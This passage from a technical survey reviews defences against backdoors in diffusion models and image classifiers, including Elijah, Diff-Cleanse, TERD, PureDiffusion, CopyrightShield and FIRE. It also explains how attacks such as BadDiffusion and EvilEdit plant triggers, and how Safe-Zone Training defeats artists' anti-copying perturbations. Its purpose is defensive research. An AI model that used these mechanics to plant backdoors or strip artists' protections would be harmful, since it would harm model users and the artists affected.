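The first loss is ordinary diffusion training on the normal image. The second penalises the cosine similarity between the network's noise predictions for the normal image and for an image containing the backdoor target. Both noisy images contain the same noise, so a network that denoised both well would make nearly the same prediction for each, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The penalty pushes the two predictions apart. Because the first loss keeps the prediction for the normal image accurate, the other prediction has to change, and the model gets worse at completing an image that already contains the backdoor target.

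This can't work as well at the highest timesteps, where both noisy images are almost pure noise and therefore almost identical. There, the term can hardly separate the predictions without making the good one worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may reduce image quality.

The repair window runs from the start of generation to the last step the detector flags. This is the first 20% for the BadT2I backdoors and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the personalisation attack. The detector checks only the first 60%, so the repair is less targeted for those two attacks than the description suggests. The repair takes 50 training steps, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

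Wang and colleagues require only that the reference model behaves normally on the suspicious prompt, not that it is proven safe. A person can check this by looking at a few of its images. This check is enough to notice a zebra in place of a dog, but it might not be enough if both models descend from the same backdoored file and the target is subtle, such as a slight change in the apparent age of the people shown. The reference model must also be able to draw what the prompt describes, and a general model may not be able to draw a private product or character.

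### Results of the repair

The table gives values for Stable Diffusion v1.4 before and after the repair. Wang and colleagues include VillanDiffusion in the detection tests but report no repair results for it.

| Attack | Attack success rate | FID, triggered prompts | FID, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single token | 100% → 0% | 54.4 → 46.3 | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% → 0% | 56.3 → 49.6 | 41.2 → 46.6 |
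| EvilEdit | 46.8% → 4% | 134.5 → 60.1 | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| Personalisation | 92.9% → 2% | 179.1 → 36.0 | 54.8 → 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% → 1.5% | 106.1 → 48.0 | 42.9 → 42.4 |

The claim that the repair makes 98.5% of triggered samples ineffective comes from the average success rate of 1.5% afterwards. The 98.5% therefore includes prompts on which the backdoor had never worked, and these were more than half of the prompts for EvilEdit. Among the EvilEdit prompts that produced a zebra before the repair, the repair stopped about 91%, which is still a large effect. On the single-token backdoor, the repair remained effective when the prompt repeated the trigger, with about 0.1% of images showing the patch when the prompt contained five copies.

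The average clean FID is more misleading. It stays level after the repair only because the personalised model improved by almost 20 points. Clean FID got worse by 4 to 8 points for three of the four backdoors.

This improvement in FID may not be real. The reference images apparently come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which also supplies the training images. Training on v1.4's images makes the repaired model more like v1.4, which lowers the FID even if the model loses something its owner wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues did check whether a repaired model could still imitate known styles, using the multimodal model Qwen3-VL as judge. Scores fell by two or three points, from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, for instance. But v1.4 can also imitate these styles, so the check doesn't show whether a repaired model keeps a style that only the fine-tuned model has learned.

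The same concern applies to SDXL, where Wang and colleagues again used v1.4 as the reference. A newer model trained on an older model's images might start to produce similar ones, and measuring the distance to the older model's images would not reveal this. The repair reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 5.5%, and clean FID rose by up to 6.4 points.

Two variants of the repair help to explain why it works:

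| Variant, after 50 training steps | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference loss only | 39.2% |
| Both losses, all timesteps | 29.7% |
| Both losses, repair window only | 1.5% |

The cosine term clearly matters. Restricting training to certain timesteps seems to matter as much, but longer training without the restriction also removes the backdoor. On the sentence backdoor, training at all timesteps brought the success rate to 5.2% after 100 steps and 0.3% after 200. Clean FID after 200 steps was 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the restricted version. The restriction therefore makes the repair about four times faster and harms clean image quality somewhat less.

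### When the trigger contains a word the user needs

Target-replacement backdoors, which swap one object for another, are difficult for any method that erases the trigger, because the model must still generate a dog when a user types "beautiful dog".

If a defender uses UCE to map EvilEdit's phrase to an empty string, the model stops generating the zebra but doesn't go back to generating the dog. The attack overwrote the phrase's original association in the key and value weights of the cross-attention layers, and the UCE edit doesn't restore it.

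The attack success rate hides this failure:

| Repair of EvilEdit | Attack success rate | FID, triggered prompts | FID, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 134.5 | 36.3 |
| ReFACT | 37.3% | 148.3 | 36.8 |
| UCE | 0.6% | 116.1 | 112.4 |
| TNC-Detox | 4% | 60.1 | 44.4 |

UCE is the best of the three repairs by success rate alone, but its FID on triggered prompts shows that the images are still nearly as far from normal as before the repair. TNC-Detox avoids much of this distortion because its reference images show what "beautiful dog" should look like, so the model learns the correct image while it unlearns the wrong one.

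UCE can work well against some triggers. On BadT2I's sentence trigger, which carries no meaning the image needs, it had an attack success rate of 0.1% and a clean FID of 46.7, practically the same as TNC-Detox.

If the FID scores come from the clean prompts that Wang and colleagues sampled for EvilEdit, they don't show whether the repaired model can still draw "a brown dog" properly, because those prompts exclude dogs. It would be useful to test that, and also ordinary requests for a zebra, since the cosine term trains the model away from zebra images.

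### Masks on the training loss

A defender can also restrict training to chosen image regions by multiplying the error at each latent position by a mask. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safe-Zone Training, which combines such a mask with a limit on timesteps.

Safe-Zone Training addresses poisoned training images and was not designed for backdoors. Somebody, often an artist, adds a barely visible perturbation to pictures so that a model trained on them fails to learn what they show. This poison has no trigger or backdoor target. Safe-Zone Training overcomes the protection, so it can help people copy work that an artist has tried to protect.

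The setting is Textual Inversion, which trains only the vector $v$ of one new word. Styborski and colleagues first compress each picture as a low-quality JPEG, which weakens the perturbation. They then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M\odot\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_v)-\epsilon\big)\big\|^2,\qquad t\sim U(t_{\min},T)$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the compressed picture and $c_v$ is a prompt containing the new word. The mask $M$ is 1 over the object to be learned and 0 elsewhere. In the final version, $t_{\min}$ is 500 out of 1,000 and the mask extends 16 pixels beyond the object.

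The limit on timesteps follows from how much a network can know about the noise. An appendix to *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* derives this for latents that follow a normal distribution. For a single latent value with variance $s^2$, the result simplifies to

$$\text{Var}(\epsilon\mid z_t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t s^2}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

This is the squared error that even a perfect network would make. It is close to 1 at the lowest timesteps, where the input contains almost no noise to measure, and close to 0 at the highest, where the input is nearly all noise and the network can copy it. The prompt makes little difference to the best prediction at either extreme, so training shapes the new word mainly at the timesteps in between, especially the lower-middle ones. The perturbations are tuned by maximising the same loss, so they also do most of their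 damage at those timesteps.

Styborski and colleagues tested six kinds of poison on CustomConcept101, a public dataset for testing personalisation methods. They used features from the vision model DINOv2 to score how similar the resulting images were to clean photographs of the object, so higher scores are better.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Textual Inversion | 0.46 | 0.21 |
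| High timesteps only | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Loss mask only | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG only | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| JPEG and high timesteps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and loss mask | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With the full method, training on poisoned pictures works as well as ordinary training on clean ones. Most of the improvement comes from the mask and the compression. On its own, training at high timesteps raised the score from 0.10 to about 0.24 against two poisons but made the results worse against three others.

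Masking the loss also worked better than masking the image or its latent for every poison but one. With a masked loss, the network still receives the whole image and can use the background as context, but the new word may dominate the generated image and weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt.

The timestep limit would be a poor defence against text triggers. Safe-Zone Training keeps the high timesteps because perturbed pictures do little harm there, but BadT2I's backdoor works at those timesteps. A defender who applied the same rule to a training set with triggered captions would therefore remove only harmless timesteps.

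The loss mask is more promising. If a patch always appears in a corner and the mask excludes that corner, the training loss doesn't directly reward drawing the patch. Masking would not stop a backdoor that changes the object itself or the style of the whole image. Styborski and colleagues didn't test either case.

To find which parts of the image a word affects, they used a more direct measurement than cross-attention maps. They replaced the word's vector with a random one before the text encoder ran, then recorded how much the noise prediction changed at each position. For "a puppy wearing a hat", the attention maps of "puppy" and "hat" were dim and blurry because the encoder had already mixed the tokens, whereas the new maps marked the right areas. A defender who suspected a trigger word could use the same measurement to find its patch and build a mask from it.

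### Spatial masks against copyright backdoors

*CopyrightShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends against a real backdoor and uses spatial masks at a different stage, when searching the training data for poisoned images. It then retrains the model with a penalty added to the loss.

They address the SilentBadDiffusion attack from *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024). The attacker only supplies training data and does not alter the training process. Each poisoned image contains some features of a copyrighted picture, and its caption names them with phrases such as "finned ears" or "smooth tail". No single poisoned image looks like a copy, but a prompt that combines the phrases makes the model produce an image close to the original.

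Guo and colleagues start from an infringing output and use segmentation models to outline the features named in its caption. They then estimate how strongly each training image pushed the model towards that output, comparing only the outlined regions. A training image with a high score $\tau_i$ counts as poisoned. The penalty uses the same scores:

$$L = L_0+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i\,\text{MSE}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y,t),\,\epsilon(z_d,t)\big)$$

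$L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $N$ is the number of images flagged as poisoned and $y$ is the caption. The notation is loose, especially $z_d$, which seems to mean the decoded training sample. The second prediction doesn't use a caption, so the term is presumably meant to weaken the link between the poisoned captions and their images.

The method reduces copying but does not eliminate it. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the detector found only 57% to 60% of them. The share of outputs that counted as copies fell from 65.0% to 30.5% on a set of Pokémon pictures, and from 51.9% to 21.7% on a mixture of web photographs and Midjourney images. FID improved by about one point in both cases. With detection alone, the shares were 51.7% and 40.3%, and with the penalty alone they were 59.4% and 44.8%, so most of the reduction required both.

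CopyrightShield did better than T2IShield, which left 49.7% and 42.0%, but T2IShield is for detecting triggers that override the whole prompt, and this attack doesn't use any. CopyrightShield also requires the poisoned training set and an example of the infringing output, which a company that trained its own model might have but someone who downloaded the weights normally wouldn't.

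## Pruning channels and correcting distribution shift when the trigger is in the noise

Most of the defences so far compare prompts, tokens or attention maps. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and the noise version of VillanDiffusion use a pattern in the starting noise as the trigger. Most of the models they attack take no prompt, so these defences have little to compare.

The attacker still has to feed that pattern to the model, which users can't do if the service draws its own starting noise. The attack makes more sense where users supply the starting point, such as when they send a damaged picture for the model to restore. Chou and colleagues also tested this case.

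### The shift that the backdoor has to carry

Adding a trigger $r$ moves the mean of the starting noise from zero to $r$. To connect this shifted noise with the target image $y$, BadDiffusion trains the model on

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The trigger is at nearly full strength at the highest timestep and gone at timestep 0. It fades slowly, with about 72% remaining at timestep 500 on the usual schedule of 1,000 timesteps.

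During generation, the network has to take the trigger out again a little at a time, and it can only do this through its noise prediction. BadDiffusion therefore trains it to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx \epsilon + \lambda_t r, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

On the same schedule, $\lambda_t$ is 0.50 at timestep 1,000, 0.48 at timestep 500 and 0.16 at timestep 100. At the highest timestep, a clean network's input is almost pure noise, so the network nearly copies it into its prediction and would probably treat the whole shift as noise, not just half of it.

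### Clipping and neuron pruning, the first attempts

Chou and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack. One was adversarial neuron pruning, which comes from work on image classifiers, where the right perturbation of the weights biases a backdoored classifier towards the attacker's class. They used it to look for the backdoor target and didn't prune anything. They perturbed the weights of models with poison rates of 5%, 20% and 50% and measured how close the output came to the target image.

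Larger disturbances usually brought it closer, but the method was unstable. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the error explode. A defender who doesn't know the target would also struggle to tell a good run from a bad one.

Clipping worked better. At each step, the sampler can estimate the finished image from the current noisy one:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

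Clipping forces every value of this estimate into the range of pixel values, from −1 to 1, before the sampler computes the next step. Chou and colleagues describe this as clipping the image at every timestep, but their formula does not clip $x_t$ itself. Clipping $x_t$ would distort even clean starting noise, since about a third of its values lie outside that range.

On CIFAR-10, a public dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, the charts show that clipping moved triggered outputs far from the target, while FID on clean noise stayed about the same.

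A single pixel shows why the size of the trigger matters. Suppose its target value is 0.5 and the network predicts exactly what BadDiffusion trains it to predict. Writing $s$ for $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the estimate is then

$$\hat x_0 \approx 0.5 + r\,\frac{(1-s)^2}{2s}$$

The fraction is large at high timesteps, where $s$ is small. On the usual schedule it gives these values:

| Trigger at this pixel | Estimate at timestep 900 | Estimate at timestep 500 | Clipping acts until about |
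|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 1.42 | timestep 435 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.59 | timestep 700 |
| 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.50 | never |

The estimate overshoots because the network leaves most of the trigger in place for later steps to remove. When clipping cuts off the overshoot, the noisy image loses part of the shift too early and drifts from the path the network learned. This happens in more than half of the steps when the trigger is large, but never when it is tiny.

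(The table treats each timestep separately. In a real run, the early clipping would already have changed the later values.)

A shift of 0.005 across a 32 by 32 image would be lost in the random noise, so it would hardly work as a trigger. This may be why clipping did well against BadDiffusion. The weaker results on VillanDiffusion came from a wider range of models and samplers, and this calculation doesn't directly apply to them.

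### Elijah

An, Chou and colleagues (2023) describe *Elijah* as the first framework that both detects and removes backdoors in diffusion models. The defender has the model's weights but does not know the trigger or the target, and needs no real images.

Elijah first reconstructs the trigger. If a backdoored network receives many samples of starting noise with the same trigger, the random parts of its predictions average out and leave $\lambda_T r$. The defender can therefore search for a pattern $\tau$ with this property by minimising

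$$L_{\text{inv}}(\tau)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for ordinary pixel-based models. They use only the highest timestep because the defender knows the noise distribution there and would have to run the sampler to reach any other timestep. One weakness is that $\tau=0$ also brings the loss close to zero, so the search has to end at a different solution.

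Next, Elijah generates a batch of images from noise with the reconstructed trigger. It computes the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if the model keeps producing the same target, and the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A classifier trained on models with a different backdoor attack then predicts from these two features whether the model is backdoored. A defender who has only clean models can set a threshold on each feature instead.

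To remove the backdoor, An and colleagues freeze a copy of the model, $\epsilon_f$, and train the original with the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\big\|+\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon,T)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon,T)\big\|+L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term penalises any difference, at the highest timestep, between the network's noise prediction for triggered noise and its original prediction for the same noise without the trigger. The second term penalises changes in the network's prediction for clean noise. SKD-CAG, which appeared about two years later, lacks this protection. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary diffusion training loss on clean images.

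The first two terms disabled the real trigger within 20 updates, but An and colleagues could then reconstruct a different trigger that still produced the target, so the association with the target had evidently survived. They therefore added the clean training, using either 10% of the original training data or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model. The two sources worked equally well when they compared them on one model. Clean training alone left the attack success rate near 100%.

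The first term trains the network to ignore the shift, whereas a clean network would treat it as noise to be removed. Triggered noise may therefore still produce a poor picture after the repair. This matters less than with a text trigger, because nobody needs a good picture from triggered noise, except perhaps someone restoring a damaged photograph.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. Detection accuracy was between 98% and 100%, and the repair cut the attack success rate by 96% to 100%. FID on clean noise rose by 3% on average across seven groups of models, but this average is low because FID fell by 31% in one group. It rose by an average of 8.5% across the other six, and by 17% in two of them.

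They also simulated an attacker who adds Elijah's removal loss to the backdoor's training. The backdoor failed to form, as one would expect when the two losses conflict. Making a trigger that is only hard to reconstruct would be much easier.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran Elijah's detector on VillanDiffusion models. It was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 models with fast samplers and 50% accurate on latent diffusion models. Across four groups of VillanDiffusion models, the triggers Elijah reconstructed produced the target in at most 12% of images. Elijah's repair starts from the reconstructed trigger, so it would probably work less well too, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

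### Diff-Cleanse

Jiang and colleagues' own method starts from what the attacker wants instead of from $\lambda$. A trigger should make the model produce similar images from different noise, so Diff-Cleanse searches for the pattern that does this best. It embeds the generated images with CLIP and minimises

$$\ell_s = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th of $n$ images.

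Clean models also have patterns that make their outputs alike, but these outputs tend to be plain colours or random noise. A second loss therefore penalises images whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are, is below 0.1 or above 8.5. Without this loss, detection accuracy on VillanDiffusion fell from 97% to 51%.

Diff-Cleanse flags a model as backdoored if roughly half of the images in a batch are near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Jiang and colleagues call the trigger search "black-box" because it doesn't need the attacker's settings. The search still uses their general formula for noise-trigger attacks to approximate how the finished image depends on the trigger, which avoids differentiating through up to 1,000 steps.

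The removal stage prunes channels. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes, and pruning it is the same as applying a permanent mask with a weight of 0 for that channel and 1 for the rest. To find the right ones, Jiang and colleagues give each channel an importance score:

$$I_i(X)=\sum_k\Big|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>950}\nabla_{\theta_{ik}}L_t(\theta,X)\Big|$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the $k$-th weight of channel $i$, and $L_t$ is the squared error of the noise prediction at timestep $t$. A weight multiplied by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. The sum over $k$ estimates the effect of removing the whole channel.

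The defender computes each channel's score on noisy images without the trigger, then again on the same images with the reconstructed trigger added. In each layer, Diff-Cleanse removes the channels whose scores differ most. For example, a channel that scores 0.2 without the trigger and 3.0 with it should be removed because it matters mostly to the backdoor, while a channel that scores 5.0 and 5.5 should stay.

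Removing 1% to 2% of the channels, or about three to five in a layer of 256, was enough. Diff-Pruning, an existing method that removes the channels that contribute least to clean images, had to remove 5% to 13% for the same effect.

Diff-Cleanse deletes channels instead of setting their weights to zero. When Jiang and colleagues only zeroed the weights, backdoors tended to return during fine-tuning, presumably because training can rebuild a zeroed channel but not a deleted one. In one model with zeroed channels, the target began to appear even in images generated from clean noise.

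The pruned model then trains for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 images that the backdoored model generated from clean noise. The loss adds a reference term to ordinary diffusion training:

$$L=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

$\theta'$ are the pruned weights and $\theta$ the unpruned ones. The unpruned model is a safe reference here because the inputs contain no trigger. In a comparison on some of the models, omitting the reference term worsened FID by a further 0.7 to 2.4 points.

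On a V100 graphics card, searching for the trigger took 2 to 8 minutes for CIFAR-10 models, pruning took about one minute, and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes. Training such a model from scratch took 18 to 51 hours.

### What pruning costs

Jiang and colleagues evaluated Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, and detection accuracy was at least 97% in every group. In the table, CelebA and CelebA-HQ are sets of face photographs, and the drop in attack success rate is measured with the attacker's real trigger.

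| Attack and model | Drop in attack success rate | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 8.37 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 1.00 | 3.14 | 8.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 2.76 | 4.38 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ | 0.93 | 3.99 | 6.82 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 3.62 | 7.89 |
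| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 0.96 | 3.83 | 6.45 |
| TrojDiff, standard sampler, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 4.05 | 6.44 |
| TrojDiff, fast sampler, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 2.84 | 8.49 |
| TrojDiff, standard sampler, CelebA | 0.89 | 3.16 | 5.51 |
| TrojDiff, fast sampler, CelebA | 0.78 | 3.95 | 7.02 |

Both pruning methods produced identical drops, and Jiang and colleagues say both can fully remove the backdoor. A drop of 0.78 therefore probably means that the backdoor worked 78% of the time before the repair, not that 22% of it survived.

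Targeting the trigger halves the damage to clean images, with FID rising by about 3.5 points on average instead of 6.9. The paper gives only the changes in FID, not the values before and after, so it is hard to say how serious a 3.5-point rise is. The loss would be modest for a model that started at 20 but severe for one that started at 5. Elijah's 3% is a relative change, so we can't use it to tell which repair does less damage, and Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

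They chose the smallest share of channels whose pruning eliminated the backdoor. A real defender can only use the reconstructed trigger to check whether the backdoor is gone, and An and colleagues found that disabling one trigger can leave another that works. But pruning disabled the real trigger even when the reconstructed one was fairly weak, so many triggers seem to work through the same channels.

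Jiang and colleagues also tested Diff-Cleanse against an adaptive attack that penalises differences between the model's values on clean and triggered noise. Diff-Cleanse still detected and removed the backdoor at the two penalty weights that left the model usable. The paper's main text describes the penalised values as activations, but its appendix defines them as the model's outputs. If the appendix is right, the attack didn't directly hide the channels that Diff-Cleanse looks for.

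### Better reconstruction of the trigger

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, remove the need to guess $\lambda$. They add the same candidate trigger $r$ to two noise samples and compare the errors in the two predictions:

$$L(r)=\Big\|\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)},t)-\epsilon_1\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)},t)-\epsilon_2\big]\Big\|-\mu\|r\|$$

In a backdoored model, both errors contain the same multiple of the trigger, so it cancels. The last term, with a small weight $\mu$, favours larger triggers, which keeps the search from collapsing to zero. Computing $x_t$ requires the unknown target image. TERD first uses random noise in place of this image, which makes little difference at high timesteps. It then refines the trigger using the image that the model generates from that trigger in ten steps.

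Mo and colleagues criticise Elijah's value of 0.5 for $\lambda_T$ as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The criticism is fair for TrojDiff, which relies on a modified sampler, but Elijah's value was right for BadDiffusion. The formula for $\lambda_T$ gives 0.50 on the usual schedule, and gives 1 only if the last timestep replaces nearly the whole image with noise.

TERD then uses the reconstructed trigger, rather than generated images, to decide whether the model is backdoored. For a clean model, the reconstructed trigger should be close to zero. For a backdoored model, the trigger's distribution should be far from that of clean noise, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This test also works when the backdoor has several targets, where Elijah's check for near-identical images can fail.

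With the trigger in hand, a service can screen incoming noise as well. For BadDiffusion, comparing the likelihood of an input $x$ with and without the trigger reduces to a simple rule, which flags $x$ if

$$x\cdot r > \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

TERD classified every model and every noise input correctly in its main tests, which covered 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. The result for noise inputs is less impressive because a service could notice such a change without knowing the trigger. For example, a 14 by 14 patch that adds 1 to each colour value changes 588 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and raises the sum of squares of all the values by about 7.5 standard deviations. TERD's accuracy fell when Mo and colleagues shrank the trigger to a tenth of its size, though the attacks then also damaged clean images.

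*PureDiffusion* (2024) extended Elijah's objective to many timesteps. In the longer version, Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, derive the formula for $\lambda_t$ given earlier, along with others for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\lambda_t\tau\big\|^2$$

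over the first 50 denoising steps. They then refine the trigger with a loss much like TERD's. A defender who doesn't know the attack can plant a trigger of their own in a copy of the model and measure $\lambda_t$ there, since it barely depends on the trigger. The method flags a model if either its images or its reconstructed trigger look suspicious.

Truong and Le compared the three detectors on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. The default triggers come from the original attacks, and the difficult ones are more complex shapes such as warning signs.

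| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

A detector that flagged every model would score 67%. TERD's low scores come almost entirely from missed backdoors. On difficult triggers, it detected only 12% of the BadDiffusion models and 6% of the VillanDiffusion ones.

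These comparisons all come from researchers proposing rival methods, and Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves. Elijah's weakness on VillanDiffusion is still fairly certain, because three separate groups found it. Mo and colleagues' version of the Elijah detector caught 62% of the models backdoored with VillanDiffusion but recognised only 3% of the clean models as clean.

Checking both the images and the trigger also helps when the attacker keeps the trigger close to ordinary noise. In Truong and Le's test of such triggers, the trigger check alone caught 24% of the backdoored models and the two checks together caught 97%. A later attack, *TooBad* (2026), first optimises the trigger, with the aim of making it imperceptible, and then plants the backdoor.

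TERD and PureDiffusion detect backdoors but do not remove them. A defender who wants to keep the model would have to pass the reconstructed trigger to Elijah's removal loss or to Diff-Cleanse's pruning. A more accurate reconstruction should help Elijah more than Diff-Cleanse, since Elijah's loss acts directly on the trigger, but neither Mo and colleagues nor Truong and Le tested a repair.

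## Subtracting a trigger direction from the hidden layers

A trigger usually affects many channels that the model also uses for ordinary inputs. Removing only the combination of channels that the trigger changes, called a latent direction, would therefore be a more precise repair than pruning.

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that subtracts such a direction in image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. In the paper's example, a car that reads traffic signs can't just reject a picture of a sign with a trigger sticker as suspicious, because it needs the right label immediately.

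### The displacement at each layer

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the output of layer $\ell$ on image $x$, and $x'_i$ for a copy of image $x_i$ with the trigger added. The trigger's displacement of one image, and the average over $N$ images, are

$$b_{i,\ell}=h_\ell(x'_i)-h_\ell(x_i),\qquad \hat b_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{i,\ell}$$

Jha and colleagues use the same kind of average difference to build their latent masks. FIRE subtracts it from the activations and passes the result to the remaining layers:

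$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell(x)-\alpha\,\hat b_\ell$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1. This works if the trigger displaces every image in much the same way, which a defender could check with the ratio

$$R_\ell=\frac{\|\hat b_\ell\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|b_{i,\ell}\|^2}$$

Subtracting the average displacement leaves a fraction $1-R_\ell$ of the squared displacement. The ratio $R_\ell$ is 1 if all $N$ displacements are identical and about $1/N$ if they point in unrelated directions.

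Ahlers and colleagues report that the displacements align strongly in at least one layer of most backdoored models, but they give no such ratio. They test alignment indirectly, by subtracting $\hat b_\ell$ at each of five layers and counting how many triggered images the model then classifies correctly. The table shows their results for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with directions estimated from 100 image pairs. Layer 0 is the first convolution and layer 4 is the last block.

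| Attack and trigger | Attack success rate before | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy on triggered images | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a patch | 94.5% | 91.8% | 5.3% → 91.7% | 1 |
| Blended, a faint overlaid picture | 99.8% | 93.6% | 0.2% → 93.0% | 0 |
| FTrojan, a frequency pattern | 100% | 93.6% | 0.0% → 93.5% | 0 |
| Blind | 99.6% | 80.2% | 0.4% → 76.5% | 2 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 95.8% | 91.2% | 3.9% → 89.7% | 2 |
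| BPP, coarser colours | 99.6% | 91.0% | 0.4% → 85.7% | 2 |
| InputAware, a new pattern for each image | 97.4% | 91.3% | 2.5% → 88.1% | 4 |

The paper doesn't report attack success rates after the repair, but an image that gets its true label can't count as a successful attack. The remaining success rate is therefore at most 8.3% for BadNets and 11.9% for InputAware. The paper also doesn't report clean accuracy after the repair, because the repair was tested only on triggered images.

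Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of layer. Against Blended, it fell from 93.0% at layer 0 to 50.6% at layer 4. A convolution is linear, so if a trigger adds a fixed pattern $r$ to the pixels, the first layer displaces every image by the same amount, $W(x+r)-Wx=Wr$. InputAware has no fixed pattern, and no single direction worked against it in the first four layers, where accuracy stayed below 23%. Only the last block maps InputAware's many patterns to a similar displacement.

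The weakest results came from traffic signs, where subtracting the direction at the best layer recovered 84.1% of InputAware images and 85.0% of BPP images, compared with clean accuracy of about 97%. Ahlers and colleagues write that the repair came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in over half of their 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. But their table shows only 10, including a Blind model that had trained badly and was only 57% accurate on clean images. They did not test backdoors with several targets, which may need several directions.

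### Repair at run time

A deployed system has no image pairs, so FIRE estimates the direction from about 100 clean images and the inputs that a separate detector, which it assumes is available, flags as triggered. One estimate is the difference between the flagged and clean averages. The other compares flagged images with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, on the theory that blurring weakens a trigger more than it weakens the object in the picture. FIRE averages the two estimates and updates the result with each flagged image.

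The first repair is crude because, with only one flagged image, the formula reduces to the midpoint between the average clean activation and the activation of the blurred copy. Half of the repaired activation is therefore the same for every picture. On the CIFAR-10 models in the table, accuracy averaged 22% on the first flagged image and 73% on the tenth. But for three attacks on traffic signs, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first, and for InputAware it fell from 71% to 62%.

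ZIP cleans each image with a diffusion model. By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 combinations. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the edges, took 3 to 5 milliseconds and did better than FIRE in two combinations.

FIRE tries the layers in order and returns the first repaired label that differs from the original. This makes sense for a triggered image, whose original label is wrong, but if the detector flagged a clean image by mistake, the original label is usually right, and changing it then introduces an error. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which up to 20% of the flagged images were clean, but measured accuracy only on the triggered ones.

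### Subtraction and projection in two dimensions

The alternative to subtracting a fixed vector is to remove whatever component an input has along the direction. With $d=\hat b/\|\hat b\|$, this projection is

$$\tilde h = h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers and the average displacement is $(4, 0)$, so $d=(1,0)$. A clean picture has the activation $(2,3)$. Its component along $d$ is 2, which is legitimate and might encode that the picture is rather grey. The last column of the table uses a variant that resets this component to its average over clean inputs, here 1, instead of setting it to zero.

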